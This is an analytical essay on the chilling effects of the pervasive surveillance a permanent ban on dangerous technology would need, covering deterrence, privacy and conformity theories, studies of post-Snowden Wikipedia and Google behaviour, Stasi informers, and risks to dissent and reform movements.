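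In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice Brennan wrote that such critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", withholding even true statements they doubted they could prove. Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) cites a similar economic argument about rules in general. In 1984, John Calfee and Richard Craswell argued that when people cannot tell exactly what the law requires, rational ones will "overcomply" to reduce the risk of liability.

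For example, the draft treaty on superintelligence lets anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without telling anybody. A hypothetical developer has hardware that cannot exceed 10²³ operations. She gains US$100,000 from each tenfold increase in computation and faces a penalty of US$1 million for an illegal run. Under this clear rule, she stops just short of 10²².

Suppose the treaty instead forbids "dangerous" training runs. The developer thinks inspectors could draw the line anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²³, and that it is as likely to fall below 10²² as above it. Going from 10²¹ to 10²² would still earn her US$100,000, but it would bring a 50% chance of the penalty, an expected cost of US$500,000. She stops at 10²¹ and gives up nine-tenths of the computation that the clear rule allowed.

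Uncertainty can also make people less careful. If the penalty were only US$150,000, the clear rule would still hold her below 10²², since crossing the line would gain her at most US$100,000. Under the vague rule she would do best to go all the way to 10²³, earning US$200,000 and paying the penalty, because the vague rule spreads the penalty over many small steps, each worth taking. Dru Stevenson, another legal scholar whom Penney cites, expects that some people who find the law unknowable will become reclusive and others careless. A permanent ban on a black ball would presumably carry severe penalties, so among people who can be deterred at all, excessive caution is the more likely result.

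The caution that fear of monitoring produces is a poor safety margin around the forbidden work, though supporters of a ban might welcome some of it. It depends on who is timid and who can afford a lawyer, and has no particular relation to which projects are dangerous. Lawmakers who want a margin can extend the ban and tell people where the new limit is.

Some bans cannot safely specify exactly what they forbid, however. In the "easy nukes" story, a precise description of the forbidden experiment would teach people how to do it. When a precise rule would reveal dangerous information, lawmakers have to choose between a vague ban and one far broader than the danger requires.

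### How many innocent people a monitor would flag

Even with a clear rule, the monitor will make mistakes, and because real plotters are rare, most alarms will be false. Bostrom's guess implies 8,300 plotters in a world of 8.3 billion people. If monitoring caught 99 per cent of them and flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would catch about 8,200 plotters and produce 830,000 false alarms, roughly a hundred for each true one.

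That would be a remarkably good monitor. If it judged each person once a day, it could raise only one false alarm in 3.65 million judgements. The next table shows how much this rate matters.

| Innocent people flagged | False alarms a year | False alarms for each plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million each year | 8,300 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 each year | 830,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 each day | 303 million | about 37,000 |

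The calculation also assumes that every willing person is plotting that year. If only a tenth were, the middle row would show about a thousand false alarms for each plotter.

In the middle row, the monitor flags about a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which is almost exactly the ratio at which Bostrom thought a frightened public might jail them all. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. A person flagged in the middle row has a 0.98 per cent chance of being a plotter, just below that threshold. A public that accepted the hundred-to-one ratio as a standing policy would be agreeing to jail 830,000 innocent people in the first year, and a permanent ban would keep producing false alarms every year after that.

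A large number of false alarms does not necessarily mean a large chilling effect. In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer usually responds to an alarm by asking the wearer a question, which takes a few minutes. Even if every false alarm cost US$80,000, a risk of one in 10,000 would cost the average person only US$8 a year, and few people would change their lives over that.

But the false alarms would fall on people whose lawful conduct resembles the banned conduct, rather than on average people. Suppose that half of the false alarms fall on ten million scientists, technicians and hobbyists. Each year, each of them would have about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm and an expected cost of more than US$3,300. Over a 20-year career, more than half would experience at least one false alarm. On the deterrence account, a fairly accurate monitor could therefore drive many people out of the fields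 closest to the banned technology while leaving most of the population undisturbed.

### Do people weigh the risks?

Penney thinks the deterrence account rests on bad psychology. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do not weigh costs and benefits the way it assumes, and many do not know the law. One review of research found the deterrent effects of criminal punishment to be "modest to negligible". Kinsley (2020), in an earlier article also called *Chill*, argues that the legal doctrine relies on faulty assumptions about what people know and how they conform. Kinsley proposes that courts instead ask how hypothetical speech would fare under the law in question.

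These criticisms are weaker when the monitor is a freedom tag. Ordinary criminal penalties are uncertain and slow, and people forget about them. A device worn around the neck that responds within seconds would be hard to forget. Evidence that punishment has little effect on offenders also may not apply well to law-abiding professionals, who have more to lose. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney himself described deterrence theory as "largely weakened, not fully discredited", because it needs specific conditions that real life often lacks. Pervasive monitoring might create those conditions.

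The account explains cases less well when nobody threatens punishment. Penney found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. Reading them was legal, and Penney knew of no reports of anyone arrested for it.

### Fear of exposure

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, widened the account of chilling effects in 2006 and 2007 to cover people who break no rule. As Penney summarises it, people under surveillance also fear that somebody will disclose embarrassing facts about them, steal their identity or put them on a watch list. Solove's examples include the surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr., which yielded material used to discredit and blackmail him. He also compares surveillance to pollution, because it does a little harm to everyone by making the state more powerful relative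 to its citizens.

People can fear monitoring even when it makes no mistakes. A monitoring system may correctly classify a virologist as harmless and still keep a record of her medical appointments. That record could leak or someone could misuse it, and the chance of this happening grows for as long as the record exists. If the risk is 1 per cent each year, the chance of a leak or misuse within 50 years is 39 per cent. A permanent ban would make this worse if its enforcers kept old footage to reconstruct how a plot had developed.

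The privacy scholar Neil Richards argues that people need "intellectual privacy", a protected zone for reading, thinking and talking in confidence before they are ready to defend an idea. Julie Cohen warned in 2000 that monitoring every first move and false start would "incline choices toward the bland and the mainstream", a worry Bostrom later shared. This loss is easy to overlook because a researcher under constant observation may still publish finished work while trying out fewer ideas that seem foolish, including the few that would have turned out to be right.

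American judges disagree about whether fear of exposure counts as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a complaint about the army's surveillance of domestic groups because a "subjective" chill was not enough. It repeated this reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding confidential conversations for fear of interception. They could not show that the government had intercepted them, but, as *Chill* points out, the National Security Agency does not tell people whom it listens to. Yet in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their lists of major donors. The state kept the lists confidential and the federal government already had them, but the majority thought the rule could frighten donors away.

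Researchers have found that people who say they value privacy will trade it for small rewards, which is some evidence that they care less about exposure than they claim. Other experiments, however, suggest that people who start out with more privacy try to keep it. Willingness to trade away a shopping history is also a poor guide to how people would feel about a government camera.

### Conformity

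The accounts based on fear treat a chilling effect as the absence of something, such as a speech or an experiment. In *The Conforming Effect*, Kaminski and Witnov (2015) draw on social psychology to argue that surveillance also changes what people do instead. Watched people move towards what they think is their group's norm, sometimes without knowing it. On this view, the virologist may sincerely believe that she has lost interest in her unusual project and prefers a fashionable one.

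Penney built a general theory on this idea. He argues that when people are unsure whether an act is legal or will attract attention, they do what they think others would do in their place. He borrows from Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over straying cattle by neighbourly custom and largely ignored the law, partly because they feared gossip. He also uses the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence", which holds that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, so their opinion seems rarer than it is, and others who share it keep quiet too. If the theory is right, a small chilling effect can grow.

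Some of the experimental support is weak. In "watching eyes" studies, people who see a picture of eyes supposedly behave better, even though they know nobody is there. Penney cites this against Solove, because a picture cannot reveal anyone's secrets. But two meta-analyses found that such cues did not make people more generous, and Penney replies only that later work supports the effect in narrower settings, such as discouraging antisocial behaviour. The evidence on real observers is stronger, but also easier for Solove to explain, because a real observer can damage someone's reputation.

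The 2025 book names four factors that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, personal targeting, and the power of whoever is watching. According to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, these factors add up, so surveillance combined with an unclear law chills more than either does alone. Penney argues that the response evolved because people who stayed close to the group under threat were more likely to survive. That history is difficult to test, but the theory does not depend on it, because someone who had learned in childhood that nonconformists get into trouble would behave the same way.

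Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates the theory with a crowded bus stop, where no rule tells passengers to queue, but they form a line and anyone who pushes in is scolded. Chen generally admires the book but objects that it concentrates too heavily on the United States. The bus queue suggests a more serious problem, because if every case of going along with others resembles a chilling effect, it becomes hard to say what surveillance adds. Penney answers that chilling effects involve much stronger threats than ordinary conformity does, such as systematic government surveillance.

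The theory is also hard to refute because it is so flexible. Penney says it explains silence where silence is the norm and extreme speech where extremism is the norm, so a fair test would have to identify the norm in advance. Two of his four factors, uncertainty and personal targeting, do not distinguish his theory from Schauer's, because both raise p and the deterrence formula would therefore also predict a greater chill.

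In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a response to Penney's article, Levy raises a different objection, that not everyone is equally able to conform. Many accounts of social influence overlook this and describe how "people" react, as if everyone were alike. A scientist with the expected accent and a post at a famous university can become inconspicuous by choosing a safer topic, but a recent immigrant working in a rented garage may look suspicious whatever the topic. Levy also asks when people who feel watched resist instead of complying, and how surveillance affects groups deliberately trying to create new norms.

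Exposure to surveillance is also unequal. In Chula Vista, California, emergency dispatchers have sent out police drones since 2018, and some residents say they are afraid to use their back gardens. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* cites a *WIRED* analysis showing that the drones spend more time over poorer neighbourhoods. Any single figure for the chilling effect of a ban would not show such differences.

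### A perfectly accurate monitor

The theories differ most clearly in an imaginary case. Suppose everyone wears a device that observes everything, reports only banned acts and never makes a mistake. The ban is clear, and everyone understands it and believes what the government says about the device.

| Account | Why people hold back | What it predicts for the perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | The monitor may flag them by mistake | Almost no chill, apart from discomfort |
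| Fear of exposure | Records may leak or serve other purposes | None if the device keeps nothing, some if it keeps records |
| Conformity | Observation draws them towards the norm | A weaker chill that does not disappear |

In the deterrence formula, p falls to zero, so p × L does too. The virologist's gain of US$1,000 then exceeds her US$300 of discomfort, and she goes ahead with the study. Under Penney's theory, some conformity should remain, because the device removes the uncertainty and the personal threat but not the observation or the power behind it. He gives the example of an airline passenger who shifts in the seat because a stranger is reading over their shoulder, even though the stranger poses no danger.

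The prediction about deterrence depends mostly on the assumption that everyone believes what the government says about the device. Suppose the virologist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the device secretly reports more than officials admit, and that if it does, her study has a 10 per cent chance of getting her investigated. Her expected loss is US$400, or US$700 including the discomfort, so she still goes ahead. If her distrust rises to 20 per cent, the total is US$1,900 and she gives up the study, although the device has not changed. Engineers can make a monitor more accurate, but its deterrent effect depends on what wearers believe about it, and they cannot easily check what it reports.

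If people who fully trusted the device still held back, either Penney's conformity explanation or discomfort at being observed could account for it. Looking at who held back, and from what, would better distinguish the two. Discomfort should make people do less of anything they prefer to do in private, whether or not it is popular, whereas conformity should quieten people with unusual opinions and leave those who agree with the majority talking as freely as before. The conformity prediction also depends on whether people treat a machine as an audience when no human ever sees what it records.

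Monitoring may deter people who break no rule because they fear being accused by mistake, or because observation itself makes them conform. The reason matters little if a ban can be enforced at a chokepoint, because most people would never wear the monitoring device. Without a chokepoint, enforcers have to know the reason before they can choose a remedy. If people mainly fear mistakes, better detection and fair compensation would help. If observation itself makes them conform, unconventional people need places where nobody is watching, which a ban without a chokepoint cannot allow.

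## How much surveillance changes what people read, search for and say

Chilling effects are hard to measure because someone who decides not to read an article leaves no record of the decision. *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (Eddington, 2026) quotes Schauer's admission in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions behind the theory were "most likely unprovable". Researchers got a better chance to measure these effects in June 2013, when Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed some of the agency's surveillance programs. One of them, PRISM, drew data from nine American internet companies. The NSA had been running such programs for years, but many more people learned of them that month. If lawful behaviour changed at the same time, that knowledge may have been the cause.

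### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted about 81 million views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. It took the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. They included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Pakistan" and "recruitment".

He then fitted one straight line to the 17 months before the revelations and another to the 15 months from June 2013 onwards:

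Y = a + b × t + c × after + d × s.

Y is the number of views in a month, and t is the number of months since the study began. The variable "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, and s is the number of months since the revelations. The coefficient b is the monthly growth in views before June 2013, c is the sudden change in that month, and d is the change in monthly growth afterwards. An immediate chill would make c negative, and a chill that deepened over time would make d negative too.

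Press accounts put the fall at either 20 or 30 per cent because the paper reports both a difference between averages and an estimate of the sudden drop. The next table shows percentages calculated from the paper's view counts, where the paper gives those counts.

| Articles | What is measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | Average monthly views, before and after | 19% |
| All 48 | Sudden drop in June 2013 | 34% |
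| 47, without "Hamas" | Sudden drop | 24% |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | Sudden drop | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | Sudden drop | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | Sudden drop | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | Sudden drop | 15% |

The paper gives the first figure as 19.5 per cent, but the drop between its averages, 2,775,709 and 2,249,095 views, is 19.0 per cent. The 34 per cent figure depends heavily on the article on Hamas. That article normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the drop is 24 per cent.

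Even 24 per cent is too high an estimate of the chilling effect, because traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia fell by 15 per cent in the same month. Penney subtracts this and concludes that about 10 percentage points remain. He also compared the terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies, a similar topic that he thought should not worry readers. Traffic to the security agency articles fell by 19 per cent, only 7 points less than traffic to the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the falls became 7 per cent for the security agency articles and 25 per cent for the terrorism articles, a gap of 18 points.

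The fall in the terrorism articles was statistically significant, but the fall in the security articles was not, meaning that ordinary variation could have produced it. Showing that the two falls differed would need a separate test. The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison group and statistical correction, and an excess fall of about a tenth is a reasonable middle estimate.

Penney's paper is less convincing about whether the effect lasted. Without the Hamas article, monthly views went from rising by 41,421 each month to falling by 26,092, and Penney suggested that the chill might be permanent. But at that rate of decline, the other 47 articles would have had no views by the middle of 2020. With the Hamas article included, the trend did not change significantly.

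He also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), they rated their likelihood of avoiding a topic under government monitoring at 2.62 on average. He took this as a sign of concern. The average was higher than their other ratings but below the scale's midpoint of 3.

### The dispute over the Wikipedia figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA, and Penney gave evidence for the foundation without pay. The Justice Department hired a statistician to answer him. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argued that the revelations could not have started the decline of 35 of the 48 articles, because those articles had their busiest month before May 2013. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because monthly traffic fluctuates and an article can peak early and still lose readers in June. If the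 peaks had fallen at random over the 32 months, 25 or 26 would have come before June 2013. The actual number was 37, as one would expect if readership was lower afterwards, for whatever reason.

Salzberg's other objections are better. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, interest in terrorism would have faded by June even without Snowden's revelations. The article on ammonium nitrate, a chemical that press reports linked to the bombs, had 138,363 views that April, against an average of about 49,000 in the months on either side. People also read these articles less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the revelations were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. Salzberg moved the break in the model to April and then to May, and found a statistically significant change each time.

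Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered by testing which month best fitted the data as the breakpoint. He left out one data point at a time, refitted the model with the break in March, April, May or June, and measured the errors. June fitted better in 46 of 48 comparisons, whether or not he included the articles on ammonium nitrate and jihad. He also showed that views of the four most sensitive articles rose until June and then dropped.

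That answers the objection that a break in any other month would fit equally well, but it does not rule out the Boston Marathon bombing as an explanation. If interest rose in April and May after the bombing and then fell over the summer, the best-fitting break would also be in June. The four most sensitive articles were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", all of which people might look up after a bombing.

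Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about later years. Salzberg found that from 2015 the typical article often had more views than in June 2013. Penney replied that the later counts included mobile views and the earlier ones did not. Mobile access added more than 100,000 views to the Hamas article alone in May 2018. Penney is right that the figures are not comparable, but the growth of mobile reading also weakens his claim of a lasting decline. The Signpost's otherwise admiring review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), noted that readers were moving from desktop computers to phones, so desktop counts would have drifted down anyway.

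The court dismissed the lawsuit because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets, according to the legal research service Midpage. The drop in June 2013 is consistent with a modest chilling effect, but the Boston bombing and the time of year may explain part or all of it.

### Google searches

Alex Marthews, who ran a small civil liberties group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already looked for an effect on Google searches. They also used Homeland Security keywords, along with about 50 fairly neutral terms for comparison. People rated how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend.

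Searches for the sensitive terms fell after the revelations about NSA surveillance. The size of the fall depends on the version of the paper and the group of terms. Penney cites 5 per cent, while another version gives about 10 per cent for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. Tucker had seen reasons to expect no effect. In a note included in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), she allowed that the revelations might not interest many people.

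The countries where the study found a change also differ between versions. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a "small but definite" change in the United States and none in other countries, and called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Eddington writes that a later version found that searches fell across the United States and 40 of its trading partners.

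Americans who cut back on some searches seem to have worried more about the government's suspicion than about their secrets leaking. Priceonomics, an online magazine, reports that they did not cut down on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", although people abroad did. If Americans had mainly feared leaks, those searches should have been among the first to fall. People in other countries may have feared both leaks and suspicion.

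Google published only relative figures, each scaled from 0 to 100, so Marthews and Tucker could not count searches. A term's share can shrink without anybody avoiding it. If people search for "dirty bomb" as often as before while all other searching grows by 5 per cent, the term's share falls by about 4.8 per cent. Comparison with the neutral terms offers some protection against mistaking this for avoidance, because their shares should shrink too. People may also have moved to another search engine, which is a larger problem because they would have lost no information.

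Two other studies found weaker evidence of a chilling effect. Sören Preibusch tracked searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, until January 2014. As Penney reports, people did more to protect their privacy straight after the revelations, but this "faded quickly". Preibusch mostly measured self-protection, though, and someone who stops using Tor may still avoid certain topics. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment in 2013 on the fear of embarrassing disclosures online and found little sign of a chilling effect. They warned that participants could choose whether to accept publicity, so those who accepted it may already have been conformists.

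### What people say they would do

In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University tested what people were willing to say online. She told participants about NSA monitoring, showed them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State, and asked whether they would like it, share it, comment on it or write a post of their own. She also asked them for their view of the strikes and to guess what most Americans thought.

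According to the EFF, a digital rights group that was itself suing the NSA, Stoycheff's study found that people who knew about the monitoring and supported it were less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority, but spoke up when they thought most people agreed with them. This is close to what conformity theory predicts. But Stoycheff measured willingness to respond to an invented post, not actual posting, and the result concerns a subgroup, where chance patterns are easier to find. It needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

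In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who kept unpopular opinions to themselves were the ones who considered surveillance necessary and thought they had nothing to hide. This result is awkward for defenders of a permanent ban, who might hope that monitoring would do less harm if the public accepted the reasons for it.

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. He recruited them through a crowdsourcing service and collected the answers in one week in March 2014. The situations served as comparisons for each other:

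- After personally receiving a legal threat about something they had done online, 75 per cent would be less likely to speak or write about "certain topics".
- Under government surveillance, 62 per cent would be less likely to do so, 22 per cent of them "much less likely" and 40 per cent "somewhat less likely".
- Under a vague law against cyberbullying, 39 per cent would be less likely to do so.

Younger people and women reported larger effects, and some respondents said they would hold back just because a friend had received a legal threat. The ranking suggests that people react more strongly to being singled out by name than to being watched along with everyone else. The percentages are less informative, because "certain topics" could be anything and people are poor at forecasting their own behaviour. Also, nine months after Snowden's disclosures, respondents who were still posting freely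 had to predict how they would behave under surveillance that already existed.

PEN America, an association that campaigns for free expression, surveyed more than 520 American writers in 2013. Eddington reports that 85 per cent worried about government surveillance, one in six had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because of it, 16 per cent had stopped searching for topics they considered sensitive, and 24 per cent had avoided certain subjects by telephone or email. Worry was therefore about five times as common as avoiding a topic in writing or speech. PEN had no survey from before the revelations for comparison, and worried writers had more reason to reply. In 2015 it surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries and reported that self-censorship in free countries was approaching the levels in undemocratic ones.

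In 2018, it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. A few months later, researchers surveyed over 2,200 American social media users. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney reports that 42 per cent said they had changed their behaviour on Facebook, including 25 per cent who censored their posts and 10 per cent who had deleted or deactivated their accounts. The survey also found that 82 per cent said they censored themselves on social media because of privacy concerns. The share evidently depends a great deal on whether the question is about one event or a general habit.

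These figures can be consistent with the much smaller measured changes in reading and searching, because surveys count everyone who holds back at all, while traffic data measure how much everyone reads. If 62 per cent of readers each read a sixth less about terrorism, total traffic would fall by about 10 per cent.

Eddington argues that the agreement between surveys and behavioural data makes the effect more credible. The agreement adds some credibility, but nearly all of this evidence comes from the same country and the same few years, and much of it concerns one news story. Even in April 2026, Eddington relied on studies published between 2013 and 2016. If something else about mid-2013 distorted one of the traffic studies, it could have distorted the other too.

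### The sceptics

Even if people read slightly less about dirty bombs, public life may not suffer. Penney collects the main objections in Princeton CITP's *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*. Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, asked for evidence that Americans had become less politically active or less willing to hear opposing views during 12 years of expanding surveillance. He thought the evidence suggested the opposite, and that debate had been as vigorous only in the late 1960s, "another era of government surveillance".

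The Stanford law professor Sklansky calls the feared loss of independent thought under surveillance the "stultification thesis" and does not consider it worth worrying about. He notes that employees keep sending emails although their employers can read them, and officials still write to each other although freedom of information laws may expose what they write. Young people who grew up with social media also seem more expressive and experimental than their parents.

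Penney replies that the sceptics are looking for the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and overlook smaller effects when they do not find it. The figures support him, because the 48 articles in his study made up only about one in every 96,000 articles on English Wikipedia, and a 10% fall in their readership would not show up in any general measure of political activity. Public debate could also remain active while people with unpopular views dropped out of it, which is the pattern Stoycheff found.

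Posner's argument also has a problem with dates, because much of the surveillance in those 12 years was secret until June 2013 and could not have frightened people who had not heard of it. The comparison with the 1960s may reverse cause and effect, since governments spy more when there are more protesters. Neither period shows how much debate there would have been without surveillance.

Posner and Sklansky are persuasive against the stronger claim that surveillance of the kind Americans learned about in 2013 makes a whole society timid. Nothing in the traffic data suggests that it does, and the popular articles in the Wikipedia study, on subjects such as *Breaking Bad* and the World Cup, showed no significant change. Any chill seems to have been limited to topics close to the subject of the surveillance. A ban on engineered viruses might likewise discourage people from reading about virology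 but not about tax policy, at least while they believed that the monitors cared only about viruses.

### East Germany's informers

None of these studies covers more than about three years, but a permanent ban would last for generations. The nearest thing to long-run evidence comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, watched people through a large network of civilian informers until 1989. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the lasting effects of this surveillance in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021).

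The study used the fact that the Stasi's regional offices had some freedom in how they recruited informers. Two neighbouring counties with similar people and economies could have quite different numbers of informers because they lay on opposite sides of an administrative border. Simply comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones would have been unreliable, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

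Long after reunification, people in East German counties that had had more informers trusted strangers and institutions less and took less part in politics. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. These lasting differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that people get used to surveillance and carry on as before.

Still, the study is a poor guide to the High-tech Panopticon, because the Stasi also jailed people, wrecked careers and turned friends and colleagues into spies. Any of those could destroy trust without a chilling effect in Schauer's sense, so an automatic system without informers might do less damage to trust between neighbours. On the other hand, the economists compared places with more and fewer informers inside a police state. That comparison misses any harm the Stasi did equally everywhere, so the total may have been larger than they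 measured.

### From a sudden shock to a permanent condition

The High-tech Panopticon would watch far more than the NSA or the Stasi did. Physical surveillance once let a state keep files on only a little more than a third of its people, and Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, consider digital surveillance much more pervasive. Even so, in 2013 someone who was nervous about using Wikipedia could read a library book or ask a friend. Universal monitoring would remove these alternatives, and it is unclear whether the measured effect would then grow or shrink.

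Suppose that 10 readers in 100 stop using Wikipedia for a sensitive topic. Six of them find the same information elsewhere and four give up on it. If every source is monitored, some of those six will read under observation and others will give up too. With the same degree of fear, between 4 and 10 per cent of readers will therefore lose the information. The traffic data can show that 10 readers left, but not how many of them found the information elsewhere.

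Fear would probably increase under a ban enforced by freedom officers, because they would question people regularly and everyone would know somebody who had been questioned. In a 2017 survey, people reacted most strongly when the threat was personal.

Habituation works in the other direction. Suppose, for illustration, that news of monitoring cuts reading on sensitive topics by 10 per cent and that the effect halves every six months. After five years it would be about a hundredth of one per cent. But a new scandal, a wrongful arrest or a leaked file could restore the full effect. The average effect would be 0.7 per cent if that happened once every ten years, 5.4 per cent if it happened every year and 9.4 per cent if it happened every month. The monitor described earlier, which flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year, would produce over 2,000 false alarms a day worldwide. These would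 often remind people of the monitoring, unless officers handled them so gently that nobody talked about them.

The effect could also reinforce itself. If investigators follow up 1,000 cases a year among 100,000 people who read about a sensitive subject, each reader has a 1 per cent chance of being investigated that year. If the more cautious half stop reading, the chance rises to 2 per cent for the rest, and some of them will then stop as well. Investigators could prevent this by following up fewer cases as the group shrank, but the unusually determined readers who remain may look more suspicious to them.

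People born under the ban would have no memory of life without it. Sklansky's point about the young suggests that they might be at ease. They might equally have learned as children which subjects to avoid, in which case they would not feel deterred and would say so in a survey.

Researchers would struggle to tell these possibilities apart. The American government has told its own civil liberties watchdog that it has "no reliable way" to assess whether one of its surveillance programs chills speech, Eddington reports. The Wikipedia and Google studies relied on data from before people knew about the surveillance, and the Stasi study relied on neighbouring places with different amounts of it. After a few generations of uniform worldwide monitoring, neither comparison would be possible. Enforcers could create one by watching some regions less closely than others for a few years, but if the technology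 were a black ball, someone would build it in those regions.

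## Effects on dissent and new social movements

Surveillance that would drive away a tenth of an encyclopedia article's readers can reduce a social movement's support by far more than a tenth, because a movement begins with a few people whom others join later. If surveillance deters those first few, the others may never join.

Monitoring could keep people away from marches, strikes and other open protest. It could also discourage the private conversations in which people find out that others share their complaint and decide to organise. Marchers already expect the police to see them, so a freedom tag would add less risk for them than for people holding a first meeting in somebody's kitchen. Monitoring could also prevent the lawbreaking that sometimes precedes reform, when people live in a way the law forbids and their neighbours gradually come to accept it. Whether the tags would prevent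 this depends on which laws their operators enforce.

### Reforms that began with lawbreaking

Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of privacy software, made the argument about lawbreaking in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), published within days of Snowden's first revelations. Marlinspike points out that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana, which people there had been smoking illegally for decades. Marlinspike argues that if the police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s, nobody would have seen a same-sex relationship or tried marijuana, so voters would have had no experience on which to base a change in the law. Marlinspike thinks free speech would not have made up for this, because people's desires depend more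 on what they have lived with than on what they have heard discussed.

In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, the security technologist Schneier (2018) describes a similar process in stages. He thinks that a few people first privately try something forbidden and find it harmless. A community forms around it, then a counterculture, and finally a political movement that changes the law. He writes that campaigners for gay rights eventually won the argument through publicity, but that the early organising needed privacy. He suggests that with modern surveillance Prohibition might have lasted to this day. Recipes for spirits would have been hard to share and speakeasies impossible to hide, and fewer people would have asked what life without the ban would be like.

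Both writers overstate how much reform depends on local lawbreaking. Minnesotans could learn about same-sex marriage from Massachusetts, where it had been legal since 2004. Strict enforcement can also turn people against a law. If Colorado had jailed every marijuana smoker, many voters would have had a relative in prison. Prohibition lasted only 13 years, and most of the voters who ended it could remember when drinking was legal. But nobody remembers life before a law that has lasted longer than a lifetime, and if a law is enforced in every country, people can't observe life without it elsewhere. The writers' argument is therefore much stronger for a law enforced perfectly everywhere for a century than for one enforced in a single state for ten years.

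However, this argument does not obviously apply to a permanent technology ban. A ban on engineered viruses does not forbid marijuana or same-sex relationships, and nobody wants people to test in private whether a black ball is harmless. The argument works only if the monitors see everything and enforce every law, or if function creep later extends the surveillance to other laws.

The High-tech Panopticon would probably be used to enforce ordinary laws, because Bostrom expects the savings from doing so to cover its cost. In Minnesota before 2001, those laws included one against sodomy. A government could use the tags only to prevent mass destruction and leave other lawbreakers alone, but it would give up most of the savings.

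Broad monitoring also allows selective punishment. Marlinspike notes that American federal criminal law fills about 27,000 pages, and that possessing a lobster below a certain size is a federal crime. If everyone has broken some law and monitoring has recorded it, officials can punish whomever they like. A government could then suppress dissent without outlawing it, by prosecuting dissidents for unrelated offenses.

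A reader commenting on Schneier's essay objected that Colorado legalized marijuana after 13 years of post-9/11 surveillance, perhaps because the authorities had more important things to worry about. Authorities with extensive surveillance can evidently ignore an illegal habit they don't care about. That is somewhat reassuring about a system built to find weapons, but it depends on the priorities of whoever runs it.

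### The 99 per cent condition

Bostrom wants the system to have a limited purpose. He writes that a vulnerable world gives reason to build the capacity to suppress activities that "a very large supermajority" of the population very strongly disapproves of. His definition of the semi-anarchic default condition puts the figure at more than 99 per cent. Hardly any reform movement would be at risk at that threshold, since in a state of five million people a practice would be safe as long as at least 50,000 of them did not very strongly disapprove of it.

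The condition would also protect much of what a ban on development forbids. Nearly everybody opposes killing a billion people, but there is no such consensus against training a large AI model or studying a dangerous virus. Bostrom's argument therefore supports stopping attacks, but a ban on the research needs a further argument.

It is hard to see what would hold a government to the condition. A camera that can detect an act opposed by 99 per cent of people can also detect one opposed by 60 per cent. Bostrom's wording also varies. He says states should create the capacity to prevent any action that is "highly illegal", which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. Elsewhere he requires disapproval from a supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" as well as of the population. That would protect practices that powerful people favour, while a group with little power would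 need to be large enough to prevent a supermajority of the population from opposing its practices.

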